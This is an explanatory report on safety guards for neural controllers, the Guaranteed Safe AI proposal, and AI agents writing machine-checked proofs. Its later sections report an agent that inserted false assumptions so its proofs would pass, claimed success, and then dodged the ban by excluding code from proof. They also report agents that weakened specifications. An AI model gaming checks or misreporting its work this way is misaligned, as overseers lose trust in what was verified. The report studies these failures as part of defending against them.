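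The usual design is the simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a primary controller that does the work and may be a neural network or a human pilot, a backup controller that can keep the system safe, and a monitor that decides when to hand over to the backup. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, with its two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Because the backup only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it can be much simpler than the primary controller.

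### When the whole system is safe

Like Winter and Kapur's train controller, the monitor has to act before a bad state becomes unavoidable. It therefore works with recoverable states, meaning those from which the backup can avoid every bad state from then on. The whole system is safe if five conditions hold:

- The system starts in a recoverable state.
- From any recoverable state, the backup avoids bad states for good.
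- The monitor hands over while the state is still recoverable, whatever the network does before the next check.
- The model behind the monitor's predictions allows for everything the real machine and its sensors may do.
- The network has no way to reach the motors except through the guard.

The proof is by induction, like the one for the dishwasher. At each check, either the system will still be recoverable at the next check or the backup takes over now. The proof allows the network to issue any command, as Mayo and colleagues did for a broken part.

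### A worked example

Suppose a network is flying an aircraft straight and level at 200 metres per second towards a line it must not cross. The backup banks the aircraft by 60 degrees and turns it away. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the radius of a level turn at speed *V*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity:

`R = V² / (g × tan(bank angle))`

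Here that is 200² / (9.81 × 1.73), or about 2,350 metres. The aircraft also needs time to roll into the turn, say 3 seconds, and the monitor checks its position only once a second.

| Part of the manoeuvre | Distance used |
|---|---|
| Flying on until the next check | 200 m |
| Rolling into the turn, counted as straight flight | 600 m |
| Turning until parallel to the line | 2,350 m |
| Total | 3,150 m |

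The monitor should hand over to the backup at any check that finds less than 3,150 metres left. With at least that much left, the network can fly for another second and still leave the 2,950 metres the backup needs. This threshold assumes a straight approach. If the network banked the wrong way during that second, the backup would need more room, so a real guard recalculates the backup's path from the aircraft's current state.

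A backup that turns more gently must take over sooner. At a 30-degree bank, the people on board feel 1.15 times their normal weight instead of twice, but the turn radius grows to about 7,060 metres. With the same allowances, the backup takes over from the network almost 8 kilometres from the line.

The calculation also assumes still air. The manoeuvre takes about 22.5 seconds, so a 20-metre-per-second wind blowing towards the line would put the aircraft about 450 metres past the line by the time it had turned parallel to it. The fourth condition would then be false. Engineers can restore the guarantee by adding a margin for the strongest wind possible, which leaves the network less airspace.

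### Blending and checking in flight

A sudden change of control can be dangerous in itself, so Singletary and colleagues mix the two commands instead of switching between them:

```
command = (1 − λ) × primary + λ × backup
λ = e^(−β × h)
```

The margin *h* is the room that would be left if the backup took over now. The guard calculates it by simulating the backup manoeuvre, finding the moment with the least room, and checking that the manoeuvre ends in a state known to be safe. The constant β sets how sharply the guard reacts. If *h* is in seconds and β is 0.5, the backup supplies less than 1 percent of the command at a margin of 10 seconds, 37 percent at 2 seconds, and all of it at zero. At the edge of the recoverable states, the guard therefore uses only the backup's command, which keeps the system within those states. Singletary and colleagues use this to prove that the blended controller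 keeps the system within them too.

Engineers disagree about how much to verify in advance. One school verifies the backup, the monitor and the switch before the system runs, while another checks the backup's plan during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof about the backup with runtime checks. The guard accepts the primary controller's next command only if a checked plan for reaching safety will still exist afterwards. Otherwise it follows the last plan that passed. The backup can therefore be a neural network too, because a bad plan from it fails the check. The paper applies the method to models of F-16 aircraft flying in groups and proves that they would not collide even though their neural controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

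### Flight tests

Singletary and colleagues tested their guard on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. Over five flights, the pilot tried to break the limits.

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Exceeded by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Held, with some bouncing near the limits |
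| A line on the map | Flew straight at it, then kept trying to roll towards it | Held |
| Line, floor and load together | Attacked them repeatedly for 10 minutes | Line and floor held, load slightly exceeded |

The paper counts all 14 test points as successes, but the requirement "never above 4 g" strictly failed. The model treated the aircraft's response to a command as a simple delay, and the real response overshot. A margin on the commanded load or a better model would fix this. The model also leaves out wind and treats the aircraft as a point.

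Fourteen successful tests are weak evidence about rare failures. By the formula applied to weapon accidents, they rule out only failure rates above about 19 percent, and the tests were not random samples anyway. They were mainly useful for checking the model, which is how they exposed the overshoot. Singletary also runs 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology for robots.

In these flights, the guard supervised a human pilot, not a neural network. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), put a neural network in control of the VISTA, but only in simulation. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) reports that a neural network steered a small satellite in orbit while its guard ran in "shadow mode", which shows how the guard would have responded without letting it intervene. The U.S. Air Force makes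 a stronger claim in *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, saying that a three-hour flight by an AI-controlled jet "proved out a multi-layer safety framework".

Automatic guards predate the current interest in AI. Auto GCAS pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* credits the system to the Air Force laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA. NASA has also flown an aircraft with several onboard safety functions that detect hazards and command manoeuvres to avoid them (Ancel, 2024).

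A guard may be the only practical way to get a neural network approved. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) call neural controllers "difficult or impossible to certify" under the American military's airworthiness criteria, and base their certification argument on a guard instead. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) describes a flight test of a guarded neural controller that still has a human safety pilot ready to take over at any time.

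### "Never" without "always"

A guard can enforce a "never" requirement only for a hazard it can measure. An aircraft, for example, can measure its distance from a line. If a dishwasher uses a camera and network to decide whether the door is closed, a guard that relies on the same network inherits its mistakes. The engineer has to give the guard a separate door switch, so that the pump's safety no longer depends on the camera.

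The "always" half is harder. A guard that gave control to the backup at the start and never returned it would satisfy every theorem in this section. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup in the traditional simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over. The paper's version returns control to the network and retrains it after its mistakes, which gives the network another chance to do its job but does not guarantee that it will.

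Engineers could add a deadline, such as "if the pump has not started within ten seconds, start it". This works when the guard can recognise that action is due and carry it out. But if an interceptor must fire when a network recognises an incoming missile, a guard that could reliably recognise the missile would make the network unnecessary.

A guard also cannot catch a wrong judgement that stays within the permitted bounds. A guard that keeps a drone inside a boundary will not stop it from photographing the wrong building there. If a network advises a commander, a guard can reject any recommendation that is not on an approved list, but it will let through the worst option on that list.

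Guards can also intervene unnecessarily. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that their guard took effect relatively far from the altitude floor. On a weapon, an unnecessary intervention could cause a dud.

### Guards and strong links

Like a simplex monitor, strong links and exclusion regions spare designers from trusting every part, but their default is the opposite. A simplex monitor lets commands through until it detects danger, so if it fails silently, the network's commands still go through. A strong link blocks signals by default and is designed to keep blocking them if it fails. This suits a weapon because a weapon that does nothing is safe. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, since its backup controller needs working sensors, engines and computers to keep it flying.

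Engineers can borrow part of the idea by having the monitor send a constant "all clear" and switching to the backup whenever the signal stops. This protects against a monitor that stops working, but not against one that calculates the wrong answer. A strong link has less to get wrong because it does not estimate its own position, predict a path or rely on assumptions about the wind. The unique signal that operates it also carries a human decision, whereas a monitor can only compare measurements with limits.

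Weapon designers try to make their switches fail independently, but a network and its monitor often share an altimeter or a position signal, so one bad reading can cause both to fail.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this kind of assurance for AI systems in general, including ones much more capable than a flight controller. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the model, the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it does not. In the aircraft example, the three components would be the equations of motion, the line, and the check on the backup's path.

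Dalrymple and colleagues start their case from the limits of testing. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing could also miss a planted trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect, or a system that behaves well only when it detects a test. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

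The proposal's greatest strength is that nobody has to understand the network. A co-author of the paper, commenting on a later defence of it, describes a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The AI must supply a solution and a proof that it meets the specification, and the gatekeeper lets the solution through only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof takes little computation, however large the AI that found it, whereas tools that verify networks directly have difficulty even with small transformers.

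### Is there a good enough model of the world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make the Perseverance Mars lander's software fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of a Mars mission.

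He thinks the threats people most fear from AI are much harder to model than a landing. To predict exactly what a new virus would do, researchers would have to simulate a human body, which has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. They would also need data on the body's starting state, and Google's map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

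Nora Ammann, another co-author, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. To screen a virus, she would check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells rather than simulate a body. She would reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it errs on the safe side. Martinez Suñe adds that Guaranteed Safe AI does not require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

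The reply addresses the demand for exact simulation. The aircraft guard's margin for wind similarly depends on the strongest possible wind, not a forecast. But someone still has to know that the bound is true. Dickson points out that DNA inserted directly into a human cell can also do harm, which a test for viral entry would miss. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers modelling of this kind far beyond present biology, partly because the function of much human RNA is unknown.

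A bound can also be true but useless. If the model allows people to react to a message in any way, no message is provably safe. Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for domains that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. One critic replied that advocates cite closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible and the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important, which seems fair. The same critic thought that runtime monitoring would be pointless if a system's designers believed they had a guarantee. This is less convincing, because the guarantee depends on the model, and a monitor can detect when the world no longer matches the model.

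Ammann would counter manipulation by limiting how much an AI can communicate. If a proof shows that a solution is the only correct one, the AI can either give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have only one solution, though she would also accept a looser limit on the choice. Even one bit can be too much when the question is whether an attack is under way, because a yes or no answer takes only one bit.

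Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme based on these ideas since 2024. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why ARIA cancelled the second phase of the programme's machine-learning work. He expected ordinary AI models to acquire the necessary skills soon, and thought the selection would probably have ended with no successful team. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that the programme has moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading example is a formally verified firewall. Dickson's objection is weakest there, because a firewall is software and he accepts that engineers can already obtain the kind of guarantee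 it needs.

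## What proofs cost, and what AI proof tools have changed

In 2026 several teams reported that ordinary AI models could write large machine-checked proofs about real software, much as Dalrymple had expected. How much this saves depends on which parts of a proof cost the most, and few projects have recorded that.

### What people spent before AI

LOCK was an operating system designed to keep data of different classification levels apart. Honeywell and then its spin-off Secure Computing built it from 1987 to 1992 under an American government contract that required staff to log their hours by task. Smith (2001) used those logs in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* and found that designing, coding and testing the security-critical software took 64,448 hours. Formal specification and proof took another 37,581, an increase of 58 percent. Smith thinks the true increase was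 smaller, because the 64,448 hours leave out system-level design and integration.

The formal work took about 19 person-years, at 2,000 hours a year, and covered only the design. The team also tried to specify the code formally, but those specifications became too complex for the proof software of the time. Writing the specifications and the supporting lemmas that the prover needed took the most time, 21,635 hours. Comparing the specifications with the code took 9,217 hours, although the team finished this for only part of the system. Verification itself took the remaining 6,729 hours.

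The formal work found 68 percent of the security flaws detected in LOCK's critical mechanisms. From 1993 the company turned LOCK into a product, the Standard Mail Guard, which connects military email systems with different classification levels. Formal methods could detect only 14 percent of the flaws in that project. Smith concludes that the value of formal work depends on how many of a system's essential properties the formal model includes.

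The best-known figures for proof effort come from seL4, a microkernel, which is a small program at the core of an operating system that controls memory and decides which other programs may communicate. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) breaks down the effort, using weekly records for some figures and rough estimates for others.

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
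| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the detailed design matches the abstract specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code matches the detailed design | 3 |
| Proofs of security properties | 4.1 |
| Verification of the compiled binary | 2 |

The tools, specifications and two matching proofs for the seL4 kernel together took 20.5 person-years, about nine times the effort of writing the kernel. Klein and colleagues expected that a team repeating the work on a new kernel could reuse the tools and would need only 6 person-years. They estimated that the kernel and its correctness proof cost $362 per line of code, and that a repeat would cost $127 per line. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof is 200,000 lines long for 7,500 lines of verified C, or about 27 lines of proof per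 line of code.

People were already using the C code when work on its proof began. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects, and work on the proof found another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typos or a misread specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

Changing a verified kernel also takes a lot of effort. One small optimisation took a day to write and two or three days to verify, and a redesign of the scheduler, which decides what runs next, took nine person-months of proof work.

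Trustworthy Systems gave a cost of $200 to $400 per line for critical verified code when describing a project, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to put seL4 into a military drone. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says only that projects like the CompCert compiler typically take multiple person-years of expert effort.

No public document appears to give a person-year figure for proofs about weapon logic. Armstrong describes a typical Sandia system as storing about 100 kilobytes of program, which allows a crude estimate. If each line of C becomes two four-byte instructions, the program is about 12,500 lines. At seL4's two costs per line, writing and proving it would cost between $1.6 million and $4.5 million. The real figure could be higher because weapon requirements are stricter, or lower because a controller does much less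 than an operating system.

### How a language model writes a proof

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and proofs in proof assistants such as Coq and Isabelle are written as text. The model proposes a step, the proof assistant accepts or rejects it and shows what remains to be proved, and the model tries again.

In the dishwasher proof, for example, the model might first propose induction on the requirement as written, that the pump never runs with the door open. The proof assistant accepts the step and lists the remaining cases. One of them is impossible to prove because the requirement alone is too weak, so the model then proposes the stronger property, which also mentions the lock. The proof assistant accepts the remaining steps.

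He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, turn this into a systematic search:

1. The program picks up to five of the most promising unfinished proofs.
2. For each one, a small language model suggests 128 possible next steps.
3. Isabelle tries every step. When it rejects one, the program attempts simple repairs, such as replacing the name of a nonexistent lemma with the closest real one.
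4. Other tools look for counterexamples and duplicates among the results, and the program discards what they find.
5. The program scores the remaining proofs and returns to the start.

If the search fails, the program passes the 16 best unfinished proofs to Sledgehammer, Isabelle's own automatic proof finder.

Discarding steps that cannot help saves a lot of work. For one seL4 theorem about adding signed numbers, the model generated 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2 percent led to duplicates, and counterexamples ruled out 52.3 percent of the rest, leaving about 2,250 to consider.

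The score is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each step so far:

`score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n`

A proof with one step of probability 0.3 scores −1.2. A proof with three steps of probability 0.5 scores −0.69, so the program works on that one first. Without the division by *n*, the longer proof would score −2.08, and the program would work on the shorter one first. The search would tend to favor short proofs.

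The model does not have to be reliable, because Isabelle checks a finished proof the same way whoever wrote it, so a bad suggestion only wastes computing time. Framatome's change to CompCert also separates producing a result from checking it.

Nobody has to trust the intermediate steps either, because a proof that uses a wrong invariant fails. In Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, people review the specifications and the main theorems, while agents (language models that can run programs, read the results and continue without waiting for a person) supply the lemmas and loop invariants in between.

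This affects how much work a proof takes, because invariants are laborious to find. Klein and colleagues report that establishing them took 80 percent of the effort in seL4's first matching proof. That proof took 8 person-years, so a team could in principle give more than 6 person-years of the work to an author it does not trust.

### Results on seL4

seL4's proofs are public, so researchers use them as a test. He and colleagues trained their model on 26,081 seL4 theorems with human proofs and tried it on about 2,800 others. It proved 77.6 percent, compared with 40.3 percent for Sledgehammer alone. On theorems from parts of seL4 that the model had not seen in training, it proved 69.8 percent.

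The tool mostly proved theorems whose human proofs were short. When the human proof was longer than 10 lines, it succeeded about 20 percent of the time. The theorems it proved therefore account for only 36.2 percent of the lines of human proof in the test.

He and colleagues also gave the tool the opening part of each human proof and recorded when it could finish the rest. From this they estimate that the tool saves 71 percent of expert effort. The estimate treats every line as equally hard to write, but the opening lines often contain the main idea, so the true saving is probably smaller.

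Zhang and colleagues tried a similarly small model on 660 seL4 theorems, and it proved 341, or 52 percent. The conditions were favourable, because the model had up to 256 attempts at each theorem and the researchers gave it the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof. Finding these is a large part of the work. On one group of 105 theorems, the success rate fell from 54 percent to 23 percent when the model was not given the definitions and lemmas. The 341 proofs had 670 steps in total, about two each.

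Larger general-purpose models have given mixed results. He and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 to prove a seL4 theorem that takes a person three steps. Both failed, even after several rounds of feedback from Isabelle. But *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that a general coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, did better than systems built for Coq when it was given a whole lemma without restrictions on how it wrote the proof. The difference may be due to newer models, the freedom to work on a proof as a programmer would, or both.

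These tests all begin with theorem statements that experts have already written. In a new project, people also have to decide what to prove and how to divide it up.

### Whole systems

Ho and colleagues took on this larger job for SymCrypt, the Windows cryptography library. Their tools translate Rust programs into functions in the proof assistant Lean, and agents then write the proofs. One simplified example finds the remainder when *x* is divided by 3,329 without doing a slow division. It multiplies *x* by 1,290,168, divides by 2³² and rounds down, then subtracts 3,329 times the result from *x*. For *x* = 5,000 the rounded result is 1, and 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671, which is correct. The theorem is that the answer is correct and the program does not crash, provided that *x* is less than 6,658. Anyone verifying code that calls the function has to prove that *x* meets this condition.

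The project has 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust. At the start, one layer of one algorithm took about six months to verify. By September 2026, an agent took about a week to specify, write and verify an entire additional algorithm, and people took a few days to review it. Ho and colleagues decline to calculate a productivity gain from this, because their tools improved so much during the project.

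In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code and was not designed to be verified. The proof covers the compiled kernel running on a published model of a RISC-V processor that describes even the separate stages of a single instruction, so the proof does not depend on the compiler being correct.

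One theorem that follows is that if someone types `echo hello world` on the console, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a list of permitted errors. This holds for any interleaving of eight processor cores and after a power failure at any moment. The proof is close to what Sandia's engineers mean by One Q.E.D., since one proof assistant checks a single argument from the hardware model up to the visible behaviour. But the theorem is only a safety property, so a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich rely on running xv6 to show that it does produce output.

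The work took 102 days, including the time to build the proof framework. If Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on it every day, that is about 200 person-days, compared with 20.5 person-years for seL4. This comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from an existing logic for concurrent programs and an existing processor model, whereas the seL4 team had to build most of its tools. The xv6 proof also does not yet cover the confidentiality properties that seL4's does. But it does cover the binary and several cores running at once, and the difference in tools alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

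The two authors designed the main abstractions and specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | 7,500 | 200,000 | 27 |
| SymCrypt, partly by agents | 16,700 | 237,000 | 14 |
| xv6, mostly by agents | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 240 |

The xv6 proof is so long partly because it reasons about individual instructions. The agents also spelled out steps that a person would leave to automation, which makes the proof longer but quicker to check. Few people would want to maintain it. Every change to the kernel's source code shifts the instructions and breaks proofs, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that an agent could repair them within several hours.

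Proving xv6 exposed 11 bugs in the kernel and one of its programs. One bug let the processor run old instructions it still held after the kernel had loaded a new program into the same memory. The proof also stalled on an error in the processor model, which let one core accidentally restore a memory mapping that another had just deleted. The model's developers confirmed the error. Engineers normally have to trust such a model, but attempting a proof can sometimes expose a mistake in it.

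### How much cheaper?

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp 2026) gives the clearest estimate of how much human time AI agents save. Philipp supervised agents that wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for proof. A junior developer had needed about six weeks to write FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, and prove it free of run-time errors such as overflows. With agents, this took about six hours of supervision, a fortieth of the time. Allowing for review and preparation, Philipp estimates that agents cut human time by a factor of 20 to 40, but he calls the comparison illustrative only.

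It is one example, and Philipp's agents proved modest properties. Their software passed 49,280 proof checks, but for most modules these show only that the program will not crash, overflow or read outside its memory. The agents proved that the results were correct for only a few of the simpler algorithms.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends for a few weeks, directed agents that proved a network design correct and prepared it for manufacture as a chip. The article claims that verification now saves time overall, because without it nobody could rely on what the agents produce. It also concedes that, although AI has made proofs easier to produce, it has not by itself made them easier to trust.

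There is little public evidence that this work is reaching weapons. None of the publications listed on the web page of Sandia National Laboratories' formal verification team is about proofs written by language models, although the page predates the results above. Secrecy is an obstacle, since a laboratory could not send a classified design to a commercial AI service. Zhang and colleagues built their model to be small enough for an organization to run on its own computers, partly for security reasons.

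### What the checker cannot catch

A proof checker establishes that a theorem follows from its premises. It does not establish that the theorem is worth having. Suppose the dishwasher must switch off its heater when the water is above 80 degrees, and an agent writes this in Lean:

```
def heaterOn (t : Nat) : Bool := true

theorem off_when_too_hot (t : Nat)
    (h1 : t < 50) (h2 : t > 80) :
    heaterOn t = false := by
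  exfalso
  omega
```

The first line defines a heater that is on at every temperature. The theorem states that the heater is off when the temperature *t* satisfies both premises. The premise `h2` comes from the requirement, and `h1` might come from another part of the design, where somebody assumed that the water stays below 50 degrees. The command `exfalso` changes the goal from proving the conclusion to showing that the premises contradict each other, and `omega` does the arithmetic.

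Lean correctly accepts this theorem. A statement of the form "if *P* then *Q*" is false only if there is a case where *P* holds and *Q* does not. No temperature is both below 50 and above 80, so no such case exists, and the theorem is true even of a heater that never switches off. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous.

Here the contradiction is easy to see, but in a real project the two premises may be in different files under layers of definitions. One defence is to require a proof that some value satisfies all the premises, which is impossible here. If someone then removes `h1`, the theorem becomes false because the heater is still on at 81 degrees, which exposes the bug.

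Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that xv6's file system survives a crash, but their proof assumed that after every reboot the disk held a fresh copy of the original files. A real disk keeps whatever the crash left on it, so the theorem was true but did not cover any crash that mattered. An agent had recorded the problem as one of many points in a long design document, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished, expecting a yes.

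A theorem can also rest on a false assumption that someone has inserted to make the proof pass. In Evans's traffic-light controller, the yellow count must not go past 7. In SPARK, an agent that could not prove this might write:

```
pragma Assume (Yellow_Count < 7);
Yellow_Count := Yellow_Count + 1;
```

The first line makes the prover accept the statement without proof, so the check on the second line succeeds. If the count reaches 7, the addition still overflows. Programmers can legitimately use such assumptions, for example to state a fact about hardware that the prover has no information about.

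Philipp's agent did this when some of its proofs failed, and then reported success. After a human reviewer noticed, Philipp changed the agent's instructions to forbid it. The agent then began using a different setting to exclude pieces of code from proof altogether. He could not ban that setting outright because code that handles network connections needs it.

Proof assistants have similar loopholes. Isabelle accepts a theorem without a proof if the user writes `sorry`, so Zhang and colleagues counted any proof containing that command as a failure. Lean and Rocq can list every unproved assumption behind a theorem, so a script can reject any proof that relies on an assumption outside an approved list. This check does not catch an impossible premise in the theorem's own statement.

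Specifications can also contain ordinary mistakes. Philipp's agent wrote a program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, and swapped two of the values that go into the secret keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order. The opening exchange with another SSH program worked, and the fault appeared only when the first encrypted message came out as nonsense. In FrodoKEM, the agent used an encoding that is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme, and official test data for the larger versions exposed the error.

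Both faults were revealed by something the agent had not written. Ho and colleagues go further and write their specifications to match the published standard line by line, so that a reviewer can compare the two. They also run the specifications on official test data and prove general properties of them, such as that decryption reverses encryption. A weapon controller has no published standard to compare with, so its specification is harder to check independently.

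The checker itself can have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé are confident that bugs in Coq would not lead to a false theorem about CompCert, but that confidence depends on the person writing the proof trying to make it valid. An agent that tries thousands of variations until one passes is more likely to hit a bug, and it may not recognise it as one.

The programs that feed the checker matter as much as the checker itself. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their proofs from Rocq to Lean, an agent found that the Lean version of the processor model handled "and" wrongly. In the original, if the first half of "*A* and *B*" is false, the processor never carries out *B*. The Lean version always carried out both halves, including any changes that *B* made to the processor's state. Even a perfect Lean kernel could have accepted proofs about this incorrect model.

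At first Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept each function's specification and proof in a single file, and agents sometimes weakened the specification to make the proof easier. They then put the specification, the machine code and the proof in separate files, which made it clear to the agents which files they could change. People can then focus their review on the specifications.

### Why this puts no neural network in the weapon

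A language model that writes a proof is used while engineers are designing the device. Its output is a text file that stays in the laboratory, where a proof checker reads it. The weapon's chip or firmware is the same as if a person had written the proof. Nobody has to specify the language model's behavior or verify its weights, because the argument for the device does not rely on the model.

If the model also writes the firmware, the result is still ordinary code with no learned parts, and a proof can show that it meets its specification. But the code could also do things that the specification doesn't rule out. Philipp notes that an encryption program can give correct results and still leak its key through the time it takes to run. A proof about its results would not reveal the leak, so he tests for it separately.

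A model that writes weapon firmware could introduce a weakness in any behavior the specification doesn't cover, either because the model has a hidden flaw or because an adversary has tampered with it. Sandia's digital assurance campaign already treats a corrupted compiler as a possible insider, and such a model belongs in the same category. A model that only writes proofs about human-written code has far less opportunity to introduce a weakness, because it can at most fail to prove something or exploit a gap in the theorem or the checker.
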